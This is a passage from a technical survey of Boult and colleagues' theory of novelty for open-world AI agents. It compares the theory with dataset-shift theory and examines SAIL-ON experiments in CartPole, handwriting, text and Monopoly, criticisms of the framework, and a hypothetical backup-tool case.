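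The type of shift also depends on how fine the classes are. If the program sorts pictures into "bird" and "not a bird", the first thrush belongs to a known class, and its arrival is covariate shift. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* still treats such an instance as novel, giving the example of a tiger added to the existing class "animal". Under the label-based D_w, these instances aren't world novelties.

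### Samples, sensors and guarantees

One picture of a thrush is enough to show novelty, but detecting shift takes a larger sample, because shift is a relation between two distributions, which nobody observes directly. Suppose the share of streaked birds in the garden was 50% and is now 74%, and the owner tests for a change, accepting at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. With one new picture, no test within that limit can ever raise the alarm, because streaked and plain birds were equally likely before. An ordinary two-sided test has a 22% chance of detecting the change with 10 pictures and an over 90% chance with 50.

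Researchers compare collections of whole photographs with two-sample tests, which estimate how surprising the difference between two collections would be if both came from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of applying these tests to several image collections with varying kinds and amounts of shift. The best approach used a pre-trained classifier to reduce each picture to a short list of numbers, then ran two-sample tests on the lists. They also looked for the pictures most typical of a shift and for signs that it was harmful. Their work resembles detection and characterization, but for collections.

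The joint distribution P(x, y) doesn't represent the sensor or the agent. Suppose the garden's sparrows grow paler plumage one year, and the next year their plumage is back to normal but a worn lens washes out its color. Both events could produce the same P(x, y). In the framework, the first is a world novelty if D_w compares plumage, while the second is a faux novelty if D_w ignores the lens. Similarly, a program that learns to turn its camera toward the feeder will change the mix of birds it sees, although the garden hasn't changed. Shift theory can describe the new mix but can't attribute it to the agent's choice. Its definition of shift also doesn't include regret, so even a very large shift can be harmless.

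In exchange, shift theory supports proofs about learning. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, work within probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which asks whether enough training examples will very likely make a learner nearly as good as possible. They derive a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet and use it to prove that learning is impossible in some settings. They add that some assumptions behind these results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement of uniform learnability, which roughly means that the same number of examples must suffice for every problem in a family. If the number may vary with the problem, several of the negative results become positive. They also give algorithms and analyze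 how many examples these need.

Boult and colleagues' framework has neither a statistical test nor a bound of this kind. Prijatelj and colleagues' later work on sample complexity provides part of what is missing, under the assumptions described earlier.

The garden's owner would therefore use shift theory to find out whether sparrows have become more common, or to correct a classifier when they have. The novelty framework is the better tool for deciding whether to keep a particular picture for an expert, or whether the camera or the program caused a mistake.

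### Whether one theory contains the other

Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, a toolkit for changing the rules of small grid worlds, call novelty adaptation "a superset of domain shift and domain adaptation". They argue that domain adaptation covers changed distributions over the same features, while novelty also covers changed dynamics. They are right about dynamics, since a joint distribution of single inputs and labels does not describe how the world responds to an action. But the superset claim fails under the pointwise definition of novelty, because the rise from 50% to 90% sparrows is then a shift without a novelty.

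Novelties can also occur without a shift. If 1 in 1,000 garden birds has always been a thrush, a training collection of 1,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, the first thrush encountered in use is a world novelty, although the distribution has not changed. Practical out-of-distribution detectors are likewise supposed to flag the thrush, because its class is missing from the training labels, even though it comes from the training distribution.

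The framework can include dataset shift if each world state is a distribution P(x, y) and the dissimilarity is zero only for identical distributions. When the threshold δ_w is zero, every shift away from the recorded distributions is a world novelty, while a higher threshold excludes small shifts. This inclusion is mostly formal, because the researcher still has to estimate the distributions from samples and the framework offers no method for that. *AI Autonomy* (2022) takes a more modest approach and leaves covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept drift out of its account of novelty, on the grounds that others have already studied them at length.

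## How SAIL-ON teams applied the framework

To use Boult and colleagues' framework, a researcher has to fill in its parts, or slots, for a particular domain. SAIL-ON's Novelty Working Group did this for six domains in the 2024 book. Its members divided the chapters among themselves, and the editors, Boult and Scheirer, describe a common template for the domain chapters:

1. an overview of the task
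2. definitions of dissimilarity and regret
3. definitions of measurements and observations
4. types of novelty, with examples
5. experiments that test predictions of the theory
6. conclusions

The fifth part is the most informative, because definitions can be made to fit almost any domain, whereas a prediction can turn out wrong.

The domains are CartPole in two and three dimensions, image classification, handwriting recognition, text, and Monopoly. The chapters are in a commercial book, but open papers by the same authors contain the detailed results for three-dimensional CartPole and handwriting recognition.

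### CartPole with flying balls

In the three-dimensional version, the cart moves around a walled floor while balls fly about. At each of 200 steps, the agent pushes the cart forward, back, left or right, or does nothing. It receives 37 to 73 numbers describing the cart, the pole, the walls and up to six balls. The simulator has roughly 200 settings that experimenters can change.

Boult and colleagues used four dissimilarity functions, one for each type of novelty: new kinds of ball, new ways of moving, changed relations and changed interactions. One group of authors defined these functions and designed the novelties but revealed neither to the group that wrote the agent, so the agent needed its own dissimilarity measure.

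That measure tracks 64 quantities, of which 34 describe starting positions, 9 describe velocities, and 21 are differences between the agent's prediction of the next reading and the actual reading. For each quantity, the team fitted a Weibull curve to the 100 most extreme values from 3,000 normal runs. The agent adds up the outlier probabilities at each step, compares their pattern over an episode with the normal pattern, and accumulates evidence across episodes.

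The tests covered each type of novelty at three difficulty levels, with 30 runs at each level. The agent chose its pushes by simulating one or two steps ahead. The baseline, a deep Q-network trained only on normal episodes, could not report novelty.

| Novelty | Runs detected | Delay in episodes (easy / medium / hard) | Time the pole stayed up (agent / baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of ball | 100% | 3.8 / 3.7 / 3.8 | 74% / 60% |
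| New ways of moving | 100% | 15.3 / 6.4 / 4.0 | 47% / 48% |
| Changed relations | 3% | | 87% / 72% |
| Changed interactions | 1% | | 90% / 78% |

The evaluators set the difficulty levels by varying world dissimilarity, expecting smaller differences to be harder to detect. But the agent took equally long to detect new kinds of ball at every level, and it detected "hard" changes in movement almost four times as fast as "easy" ones. The pole stayed up 32% of the time under the hard movement changes, compared with 63% under the easy ones, so the levels seem to reflect how much a change hurts performance more than how hard it is to detect. Because the paper doesn't give the evaluators' formulas, it is unclear whether dissimilarity failed to predict detection difficulty or the levels did not follow dissimilarity.

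The agent's designers also guessed wrong about two types of novelty. They expected changed relations to include a tilted floor or different friction, which would show up as prediction errors. They expected changed interactions to involve the cart, which would show up as collisions. They now suspect the interactions were among the balls, which the agent could not detect because it merged the readings of all the balls.

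Detection depended more on whether the change happened to show up in one of the 64 quantities than on how robust the agent was. Boult and colleagues attribute the missed detections partly to robustness, since the pole stayed up and there was little to notice. But the agent was also robust in 93% of the runs with new kinds of ball, and it detected all of those.

The results better supported the choice of Weibull curves. With Gaussian curves, the agent raised false alarms in 28% of runs with new kinds of ball and 23% of runs with new movement, but with Weibull curves it raised none in either.

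### Labels that cover part of a picture

Image classification needs fewer slots, because the agent's only action is to report a class. Boult and colleagues' most distinctive prediction is that novelty is harder to handle when world and observation dissimilarity disagree. They expect the two to disagree when a picture could carry several labels but the dataset gives it only one, especially if that label refers to something small.

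Suppose a classifier trained on dogs and sofas receives a picture of a dog on a sofa with a remote control beside it, and the dataset labels the picture "remote control". The picture is a world novelty if novelty is measured by labels. But most of the image is familiar, so the observation dissimilarity is small and the classifier will probably answer "dog".

The paper states this prediction without testing it. The prediction agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, under which familiar features hide an unknown object next to them. But some of the difficulty comes from how dissimilarity is measured. If the training pictures labelled "sofa" had included remote controls, only the label would be new. Under a world dissimilarity function that compared everything in the picture, nothing would then be novel, and the classifier would be right not to raise an alarm.

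### Three tasks on one page of handwriting

The handwriting paper by Prijatelj and colleagues extends the image-classification theory to three tasks: transcribing a page, identifying its writer, and classifying its overall appearance, for example as clean, noisy or antique. The paper defines the parts of the theory for these tasks as follows.

| Slot | Handwriting |
|---|---|
| World | Handwritten pages |
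| Perceptual operator | The camera and the program that extracts features |
| Observation | The list of features |
| Experience | The training set, plus indirect information from the validation set |
| World dissimilarity | The pages' true labels, with the confusion matrix as a measure |
| Observation dissimilarity | Whatever the agent learned in training, with a threshold |
| World regret | Transcription errors, or a score based on the confusion matrix |
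| Observation regret | The agent's own loss function |
| Agent state | The predicted label |
| Actions | Left out of the main theory |

The confusion matrix, which counts how often the agent gives each answer for each true label, is a problematic measure of dissimilarity. The framework uses dissimilarity to determine which pages are novel, so that an evaluator can check the agent's response to them. But a confusion matrix exists only after the agent has responded, and it describes a whole test rather than a pair of pages. If a weak agent confuses two writers and a better agent doesn't, the writers would be similar for one agent and dissimilar for the other, even though the handwriting has not changed. The matrix is also the regret measure for two of the tasks, so the same measure represents both how strange the pages are and how badly the agent did. In practice, the labels determined what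 was novel, and a writer was new if the training data did not include them.

The predicted label serves as the agent's state, so observation novelty and agent novelty merge, and the choice of features determines which novelties the agent can perceive. Prijatelj and colleagues tried four kinds of features for identifying writers. With hand-designed features summarizing edge directions, the agent was right 87% of the time about whether a line came from an unknown writer. With features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, it was right 42% of the time, though it made no errors on the training data.

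### Known unknowns and new pens

The first experiment combined IAM, a collection of English handwriting, with RIMES, a French one. A neural network with one extra class for novel characters transcribed the lines, and the Extreme Value Machine handled writers and appearances. The table gives the best novelty detection result for each task. The last column is the normalized mutual information (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect detection).

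| Task | Labels correct | Novelty detection correct | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 95% of characters | 97% | 0.88 |
| Writer | 65% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Appearance | 79% | 64% | 0.33 |

The strong transcription score partly measures how well the network recognizes a class it had learned. The test counted scratched-out writing and French accented letters as novel characters, but the training data included examples of both, labelled as novel. Prijatelj and colleagues define experience as the training set, so characters that appear in it are not world novelties. The test did also include rare characters that were absent from training. Identifying writers raises a similar problem, because all the French pages count as the work of one unknown writer. An agent could get many of them right by telling the two collections apart.

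The second experiment was much larger, with about 55,000 tests. Each test was a stream of 512 to 1,024 lines by 50 known writers. At some point in each stream, the evaluators began introducing new writers or altering the letters, pens or backgrounds. The next table shows some of the altered lines, with familiar lines for comparison.

| Change | Detected | Characters correct | True writer in the agent's top three |
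|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 82% | 94% |
| Blue ink | 98% | 78% | 53% |
| Inverted letters | 33% | 71% | 94% |
| Boxes shaded around the words | 59% | 88% | 91% |
| Antique paper | 40% | 80% | 39% |
| Enlarged letters | 99% | 33% | 2% |
| Visual noise | 100% | 14% | 16% |

The same change can be harmless for one task and harmful for another, which supports the framework's decision to tie regret to the task. Antique paper hurt writer identification but hardly affected transcription, where it was a managed novelty that the agent mostly ignored. Blue ink had a similar effect, although Prijatelj and colleagues call the effect of new pens on writer identification minimal.

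However, these figures are losses in accuracy, and not all of the loss is regret. For example, the noise may have made the lines illegible to anyone.

The team also ran closed-world agents, which had no way to handle novelty. On novel lines, the open-world agent transcribed 62% of characters correctly, compared with 47% for the closed-world agent. But it identified the writer correctly on only 72% of familiar lines, compared with 99% for the closed-world agent. On novel lines, the two identified writers about equally well, at 22% and 24%. The agents also used different features, so the ability to reject unknown writers may not account for the whole gap.

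### Two predictions about handwriting

The most direct test of dissimilarity in the handwriting work bypassed the confusion matrix. The team described each writer by pen pressure, slant, character size and word spacing, and added up the differences between writers. They predicted that an unknown writer would be easier to detect the more their style differed from every known one. (The main text states the relation the other way round, but its example of similar writers being hard to tell apart matches the prediction.)

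Style distance had a correlation of only 0.12 with detection, so it accounted for about 1.4% of the variation. Its correlation with identifying the writer as new was 0.18. Pen pressure was the most useful single feature, with a correlation of 0.14 with detection, and word spacing had a correlation of -0.02. Prijatelj and colleagues suggest that the unknown writers varied too little and that four features miss much of what makes a hand distinctive. Either explanation may be right, but the result gives little support to the idea that a dissimilarity measure defined in advance predicts how hard a novelty is.

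The second prediction, about characterization, was that a new background should not change how the agent groups lines by style, because the writing itself is the same. The agent sorted lines into clusters by each style feature, and the team scored each clustering by its purity, the share of lines that belong to the most common true group in their cluster.

| Feature | Purity without novelty | Purity with new backgrounds |
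|---|---|---|
| Pen pressure | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Letter size | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Word spacing | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Slant | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The prediction held for pen pressure but failed for word spacing and slant. One likely reason is that the program measures spacing by finding strips with few dark pixels, and a textured background can fill the gaps between words. This would be a faux novelty in style, caused by how the program measures the page. The team used only the last 32 lines of each test and calls the assessment initial.

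### Familiar words in a new combination

Nianzu Ma, Bing Liu and Eric Robertson, who wrote the text chapter, also worked with others on novelty in the meaning of sentences. *Semantic Novelty Detection in Natural Language Descriptions* (Ma, Politowicz and colleagues, 2021) deals with descriptions in everyday language, and *Semantic Novelty Detection and Characterization in Factual Text Involving Named Entities* (Ma, Mazumder and colleagues) deals with statements of fact. The second paper gives the example of somebody who knows that Elon Musk runs a technology company and then reads that he acted in the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, which is surprising because chief executives don't normally act. Most earlier work on text only detected new topics, and Ma and colleagues report that such methods do poorly here because they don't reason about relations.

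The example fits the framework easily, though this mapping is a reconstruction. The world states are facts, the sentences are observations, and the result depends on what the dissimilarity function compares. If it compares topics, the dissimilarity is low because the record already contains Musk and television. If it compares combinations of a person's occupation and activity, the sentence is very dissimilar to everything in the record.

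The word "normally" is harder to account for. Unless the world states include frequencies, a single earlier chief executive who acted in a sitcom would make the sentence familiar, even if thousands of others had never acted.

### Monopoly and the origin of its categories

*Multi-agent game domain* (Bonjour, Haliem and colleagues, 2023), the book's chapter on Monopoly, applies the framework to a game with several players. One learning agent plays against three others that follow fixed policies. The opponents are most naturally treated as part of the world, because the framework's transition function takes the action of only one agent. A sudden change in how an opponent trades would then be a world novelty, just like a new rule.

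The simulator paper by Kejriwal and Thomas does not use the framework. It takes its definition of novelty, the violation of assumptions, from SAIL-ON's call for proposals, and its categories also come from the program:

| Category | Meaning | Monopoly example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | A property of known objects changes | Boardwalk is a new color |
| Class | A new kind of object appears | A third die, or a new kind of building |
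| Representation | The way the game specifies its features changes | The squares are in a different order |

These categories classify what changed in the game, while the framework's types classify where the change shows up and how much it hurts performance. The same change can be classified both ways. For example, a repainted Boardwalk is an attribute novelty whether the agent reports it (unanimous) or not (ignored).

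Adding a third die to Monopoly changes which properties are worth pursuing. With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk, two squares ahead, on the next roll. With three dice the chance is zero, because the lowest roll is 3. Neighboring properties of the same color therefore earn less. The railroads are ten squares apart, and the chance of rolling exactly 10 rises from 8.3% to 12.5%, so an agent that keeps favoring color groups will incur some regret.

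Monopoly tournaments follow the same SAIL-ON procedure as the Angry Birds trials, except that evaluators score an agent by its win ratio, the share of games it wins. The library held 45 to 50 novelties at the time. Kejriwal and Thomas do not report the agents' scores, but they mention that two of the three teams tested by then had used methods such as planning and probabilistic reasoning rather than reinforcement learning.

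The win ratio is a rough substitute for regret. It depends on the opponents, and Kejriwal and Thomas found that one of their programmed players could do worse on average when the game included a second copy of it. It also fails when nobody wins. In one novelty, every colored property turns green except Boardwalk and Park Place. If different players own these two and neither sells, nobody can build on them. Since every player collects $200 per lap, the game tends to go on forever.

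### Which slots the teams filled

The openly available papers on three-dimensional CartPole, handwriting and the Monopoly simulator use the framework to different extents. The Monopoly row in the table is a reconstruction.

| Domain | Filled as the theory describes | Filled with what was at hand | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Separate dissimilarity functions for the world and the observations | Agent regret as the share of time the agent fails | Observation regret |
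| Handwriting | World, observations and experience | Labels and confusion matrix as dissimilarity, the agent's loss as observation regret | Actions and transitions |
| Monopoly simulator | World and transitions, which any simulator has | Win ratio as regret, program categories as novelty types | Dissimilarity, thresholds and observation regret |

Leaving the framework's slots for actions empty causes no problem in handwriting recognition, because a program that reads scanned pages doesn't change the pages. Prijatelj and colleagues point out that the slots would matter for a robot that turned the pages of a book or zoomed in on a word.

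Observation regret is a more serious omission. Computing it requires the best agent with the same readings, and none of the three papers constructs one. The handwriting theory uses the loss function of the agent under test, which is closer to what the framework calls agent regret. Without observation regret, none of these experiments could measure nuisance novelty in the formal sense, and the CartPole team used its statistical test instead. Prijatelj and colleagues keep the formal definition in their theory, where their example is a stain that the agent mistakes for a letter. In their experiments, however, they apply the term to differences in writer and text that don't matter for identifying a page's appearance.

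## Whether the framework is too abstract to use

The SAIL-ON papers left some of the framework's slots empty and filled others with whatever was at hand. One could conclude that the framework is too abstract to use, but that complaint combines four separate ones:

- Only an oracle can apply the central definitions.
- Researchers can get any verdict they like by choosing the dissimilarity function and the threshold.
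- Evaluators can't compare agents with different histories on the same novelty.
- The framework has no measure of how hard a domain or a novelty is.

Molineaux and colleagues make the complaint about histories. Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023) make the one about difficulty in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*. Lawrence Holder co-wrote both that paper and the framework. The complaints about oracles and arbitrary verdicts follow from what Boult and colleagues themselves write.

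### What only an oracle can know

Boult and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, only an oracle can establish world novelty or compute world regret. In open-set recognition, nobody can compute a classifier's expected error either, but researchers can estimate it from a sample because learning theory limits how far the two are likely to differ when conditions stay the same. The framework has no such result, so it gives no way to estimate how many novelties an agent will miss if its approximate dissimilarity function is slightly wrong.

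In a simulated test this hardly matters, because the evaluator has the complete world state and can act as the oracle. In *Introduction to open-world AI*, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) report that a firewall separated SAIL-ON's ten agent teams from its six evaluation teams. They consider it essential for building open-world agents, although it makes the results hard for peer reviewers to verify.

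Evaluators of perceptual programs have a harder job because nobody has a complete description of what a photograph shows. Scheirer advises them to describe clearly everything they count as known, since otherwise nobody can tell nuisance novelty from managed novelty. After deployment there is no evaluator, and an operator can often apply the definitions only in hindsight, for example when investigating an accident.

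### Choosing the verdict

Suppose a researcher wants a particular list of states to count as novel. The following function does this with a threshold of 1/2:

```
D_w(w, w_t) = 1  if w_t is on the list and w differs from w_t
              0  otherwise
```

The novel states are now exactly the listed ones that aren't already in the record. The function meets Boult and colleagues' requirements, since it is never negative and they don't require a metric. The closest published complaint comes from SMART-Vision, the survey of video methods, which found that the framework gives too little concrete guidance.

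Changing only the threshold gives a researcher much less freedom, because raising it can only remove states from the novel set. If the delivery robot has driven on pavement with a grip of 0.8 and 0.6, a street with a grip of 0.7 is 0.1 away from its experience, and ice with a grip of 0.1 is 0.5 away. Any threshold that makes the street novel also makes the ice novel. A researcher who fixes the dissimilarity function before looking at the cases can therefore turn out to be wrong about which are most novel.

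Boult and colleagues reply that formalization forces researchers to specify each part or deliberately leave it out. They report that formalizing CartPole raised many issues they had not anticipated. In the handwriting work, listing the parts also makes it easy to notice that the confusion matrix serves as both dissimilarity and regret. But researchers can still choose a part badly, and writing down their choices limits them only if they do it before they have the results.

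T-SAL has a similar problem, because authors can describe the same environment differently. Molineaux and colleagues write that an earlier formalism by two of them, which compares only the start and end points of a change, leaves much less "wiggle room". They moved away from it partly because it doesn't capture the categories people intuitively use.

### Agents with different histories

According to Molineaux and colleagues, definitions relative to an agent's history are of limited use in evaluations, because evaluators can truly compare two agents on the same novelty only if the agents have identical experience. This claim is too strong if the evaluator only wants to know whether something is novel. Suppose a second delivery robot has also driven on packed snow with a grip of 0.3. Ice is then 0.2 from the second robot's experience and 0.5 from the first's. With a threshold of 0.15, ice is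 novel to both robots, so an evaluator can test both on it. With a threshold of 0.3, it is novel only to the first. The objection is stronger if the evaluator wants to compare how well the robots coped, because the second robot has already driven on a surface more like ice.

SAIL-ON avoided the issue by comparing each agent with a baseline, a state-of-the-art agent with no means of handling novelty. Both learned from normal instances beforehand, and both then encountered the same change. Holder and colleagues give two formulas, where P is task performance:

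```
novelty reaction performance  =  P(agent, after) / P(baseline, before)
performance task improvement  =  P(agent, after) / (P(agent, after) + P(baseline, after))
```

If the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 40% after it, and the agent wins 60% after it, the first score is 0.75 (60/80) and the second is 0.6 (60/(60 + 40)). Neither formula requires the best possible agent, a dissimilarity function or a threshold. But the second can make tiny gains look large. An agent that wins 2% of its games when the baseline wins 1% scores 0.67, the same as one that wins 80% when the baseline wins 40%. If both always lose, the second score is undefined.

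### How hard a domain is

Doctor and colleagues note that the framework describes novelty in terms of an agent's performance and doesn't assess the complexity of the domain. They distinguish complexity, the space of possibilities, from difficulty, the challenge that a specific novelty poses within that space. They expect complexity to affect how hard it is to generate, detect, characterize and accommodate a novelty.

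Their proposal divides complexity into two parts. Intrinsic complexity exists without any agent and covers everything in the environment and the possible ways of completing a task in it. Extrinsic complexity covers the agent's scoring, goals, plans and skills. For example, a rock in the path matters to a robot vacuum cleaner but not to a bulldozer.

A task doesn't always get harder as its environment gets more complex. A self-driving car's environment is far more complex than a chessboard, but driving forward one yard is much easier than beating a strong chess opponent. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex, but it can make the task easier by blocking wrong turns.

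Three measures apply to both acting and perceiving:

| Measure | Acting | Perceiving |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | Number of states and actions, and length of the paths to the goal | Number of features, of values per feature, and of classes |
| Sparsity | How few paths lead to the goal | How thinly the training data cover the feature space |
| Heterogeneity | How much the available actions and their effects vary between states | How much the features and the classes differ from one another |

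Suppose a maze has ten paths. An agent that picks one at random succeeds 10% of the time if only one path leads to the goal, and every time if all ten do. The two cases differ only in sparsity.

Doctor and colleagues also describe an earlier measure based on the agents themselves, which adds up the complexities of the simplest agents that can reach each level of performance on a task. For CartPole, they counted the layers a deep Q-network needed when it was trained at one strength of gravity and tested at another. Reaching full performance took a larger network than reaching half, especially when gravity had increased. This measures the difficulty of a specific novelty, but it requires training many networks in the changed world first.

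The proposal isn't yet a formula, because the paper first expresses complexity as one value per component, then recommends a single value without explaining how to combine them. It also leaves open how to compare domains with infinitely many states, such as CartPole, whose readings are real numbers. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) offers measures that others can implement and applies them to case studies. But two years later, Holder and colleagues concluded that there was still no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, partly because it depends so heavily on the agent. The complaint that the framework is too abstract is therefore fair, though its critics had not solved the problem either.

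One of the paper's examples shows what the framework can contribute. Engineers developed an underwater vehicle's planning system in a simulator where every change in the sensor readings meant that the situation had changed. At sea, noise produces different readings of the same situation, so a system built this way keeps replanning and may drift off course. The engineers solved this by grouping readings into boxes and having the planner treat all readings in a box as equal. In the framework's terms, the vehicle was reacting to faux novelties, and the boxes gave it a dissimilarity function that ignores small differences.

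### Scheirer's open questions

In 2024, the year on the framework's book, Scheirer listed eight open issues in open-world learning and put the need for better theories of novelty first. He asks three questions about theory:

1. Can a single theory reconcile novelty in the environment with novelty relative to an agent?
2. Does a hierarchy of novelty types have any theoretical basis?
3. Does any existing theory make predictions that can guide the design of agents?

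On the first, using T-SAL together with the framework's definitions combines two theories rather than unifying them.

The second concerns the list of eight types that SAIL-ON's Novelty Working Group drew up. Holder and colleagues illustrate the final version with chess.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes more time per move |
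| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece |
| Environment | Every piece moves forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | A player has to capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The boundaries between the types are loose. For example, the return of captured pieces could also count as a change in how pieces interact. In the versions that Doctor and colleagues print, the sixth type is "rules" instead of "environment". The list is a useful checklist for evaluators, but neither the framework nor the list's creators derive the eight types from anything more basic.

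The remaining issues are more practical. Scheirer points out that nobody knows how to set a threshold on regret, that no set of features works for both perceiving and acting, and that information about the novelties can leak from evaluators to designers. He also wants measures of the uncertainty that a novelty causes.

SAIL-ON's results complicate his view that agents need to characterize novelties to tell which ones matter. Holder and colleagues report that agents' ability to characterize novelties did not significantly help them adapt, and that performance after a novelty did not directly depend on detecting it accurately. The framework accommodates these findings because it keeps the agent's novelty signal separate from its regret.

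The framework is harder to apply to a goal from the 2024 review by Kejriwal and colleagues, who distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning and argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile. An antifragile system performs better after a shock than before, whereas a robust one only withstands it. Regret doesn't measure this difference. An agent that makes the best choice both before and after a change has zero regret throughout, whether its performance has stayed the same or improved.

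### A prediction about disagreement

The framework predicts that novelty is more difficult when world and observation dissimilarity disagree, which is relevant to Scheirer's third question. Boult and colleagues' examples include pictures with several possible labels and a change involving something the sensors don't register.

The prediction depends on what "difficult" means. If it means hard to detect, the prediction is plausible but close to obvious, since a change that hardly reaches the sensors gives the agent little information. If it means harmful to performance, the paper's own example contradicts the prediction, because a change in the unseen second cart and pole produces a large disagreement and no harm.

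The tests of three-dimensional CartPole fit this distinction, since the agent did best under the changes it almost never detected. They can't confirm the prediction, though, without the evaluators' dissimilarity formulas.

To test it properly, researchers would have to fix both functions before running any agent and decide what counts as disagreement between them, since the two can have different units. For example, they could rank a set of novelties by each function and check whether agents are slowest to detect those whose ranks differ most.

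The prediction implies one design change, adding a sensor or an action that reveals the hidden part of the world.

### A backup tool that changes an option

A software agent is a good new test of the framework because it has no camera, pole or board. Suppose a language model backs up a company's files every week and then runs a tool with the option "keep 30". In the old version, this keeps the 30 newest copies. An automatic update changes the option to keep only copies less than 30 days old, but the tool still prints "done".

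| Slot | In this case | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| World state | The copies on the disk and the behavior of each tool | Guess which details matter |
| Perceptual operator, observation | The text that the commands print | Compute |
| Actions | The commands that the agent may run | Compute |
| Agent state, state recognition function | The text the agent has accumulated, and the model that processes it | Compute by running the model |
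| Novelty states | States in which the agent reports a change | Compute |
| Transition function | What each command does to the disk | Compute for the old version, know only afterwards for the new one |
| Experience | Earlier states of the disk and the tools | Compute from logs, but guess what the model's training text covered |
| World dissimilarity | Share of copies that the two versions treat differently | Know only afterwards |
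| Observation dissimilarity | Difference between the printed texts | Compute after each run |
| Novelty thresholds | Limits on both dissimilarities | Guess |
| World regret | Value of the copies lost needlessly | Know only afterwards |
| Observation regret | Loss compared with the best agent that gets the same text | Guess |
| Agent regret | The agent's own estimate | Compute if the agent reports one |
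| Regret thresholds | Limits below which regret doesn't matter | Guess |

Before the tool runs, the disk holds 31 weekly copies. The old version would delete one, while the new version deletes 26 and keeps only those aged 0, 7, 14, 21 and 28 days. The outcome differs for 25 of the 31 copies, so the world dissimilarity is 0.81. The printed texts are identical, so the observation dissimilarity is 0. With both thresholds at 0.5, the update is an imperceptible novelty that the agent ignores.

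If the agent made daily backups instead, both versions would keep the same 30 copies. The world dissimilarity would be 0, so the same update would not be a novelty. The framework gives this sensible result because dissimilarity depends on the task.

Regret is harder to determine. Suppose we assign a loss of 1,000 to losing the copies and a loss of 1 to a trial run, which lists what the tool would delete. An oracle would delete the oldest copy by hand with no loss, so the agent's world regret is 1,000. The best agent with the same text would do the trial run only if the chance of a silent change were above 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 100, running the tool without a trial has an expected loss of 10 and an observation regret of 9. If it is 1 in 10,000, running the tool without a trial is the best choice given the text, so the observation regret is zero.

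Whether the agent deserves blame therefore depends on how often tools change silently. The framework shows that this rate is needed but can't provide it, and release notes won't help much because silent changes aren't announced.

Singh and colleagues use only three parts to study changes of this kind in terminal agents: an instruction, an environment and a program that grades the result. A novelty changes only the environment, and they sort novelties by whether the change affects what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do or how the environment responds. The backup tool belongs in the last group. Their approach needs no dissimilarity function, thresholds or regret, so it is more practical for building a test. But an investigator deciding whether the agent should have checked needs something like observation regret, which the three parts don't provide.

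### How later papers use the framework

Boult and colleagues also hoped that formalizing novelty would give researchers a common language. Later papers have mostly cited the framework as background and defined novelty in their own ways.

| Paper | Use of the framework | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Gamage and colleagues (2023) | Summary in a sentence | SAIL-ON's eight types |
| Doctor and colleagues (2023, the longer paper) | Summary and criticism | Anything absent from the agent's earlier training environments |
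| Holder and colleagues (2025) | One citation, as an example of a theoretical framework | Sudden changes that degrade performance, and the eight types |
| Singh and colleagues (2026) | Support for the claim that novelty is relative to agent and task | Failed assumptions behind a successful run |
| Prijatelj and colleagues (2025) | Starting point for a new formal theory | Hypotheses that the observations falsify |

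The 2025 retrospective is the most telling because Holder wrote it with colleagues including Ted Senator, SAIL-ON's program manager. They credit the revisions of the eight types with leading to a formal framework, but that framework is T-SAL. In the program's final phase, agents had to characterize novelties by the eight types, not by categories such as imperceptible or faux.

Only Prijatelj and colleagues develop the framework's definitions further. Their hypotheses answer part of the complaint about oracles, but their version leaves out regret, so it gives no way to judge whether the backup agent should have done a trial run.
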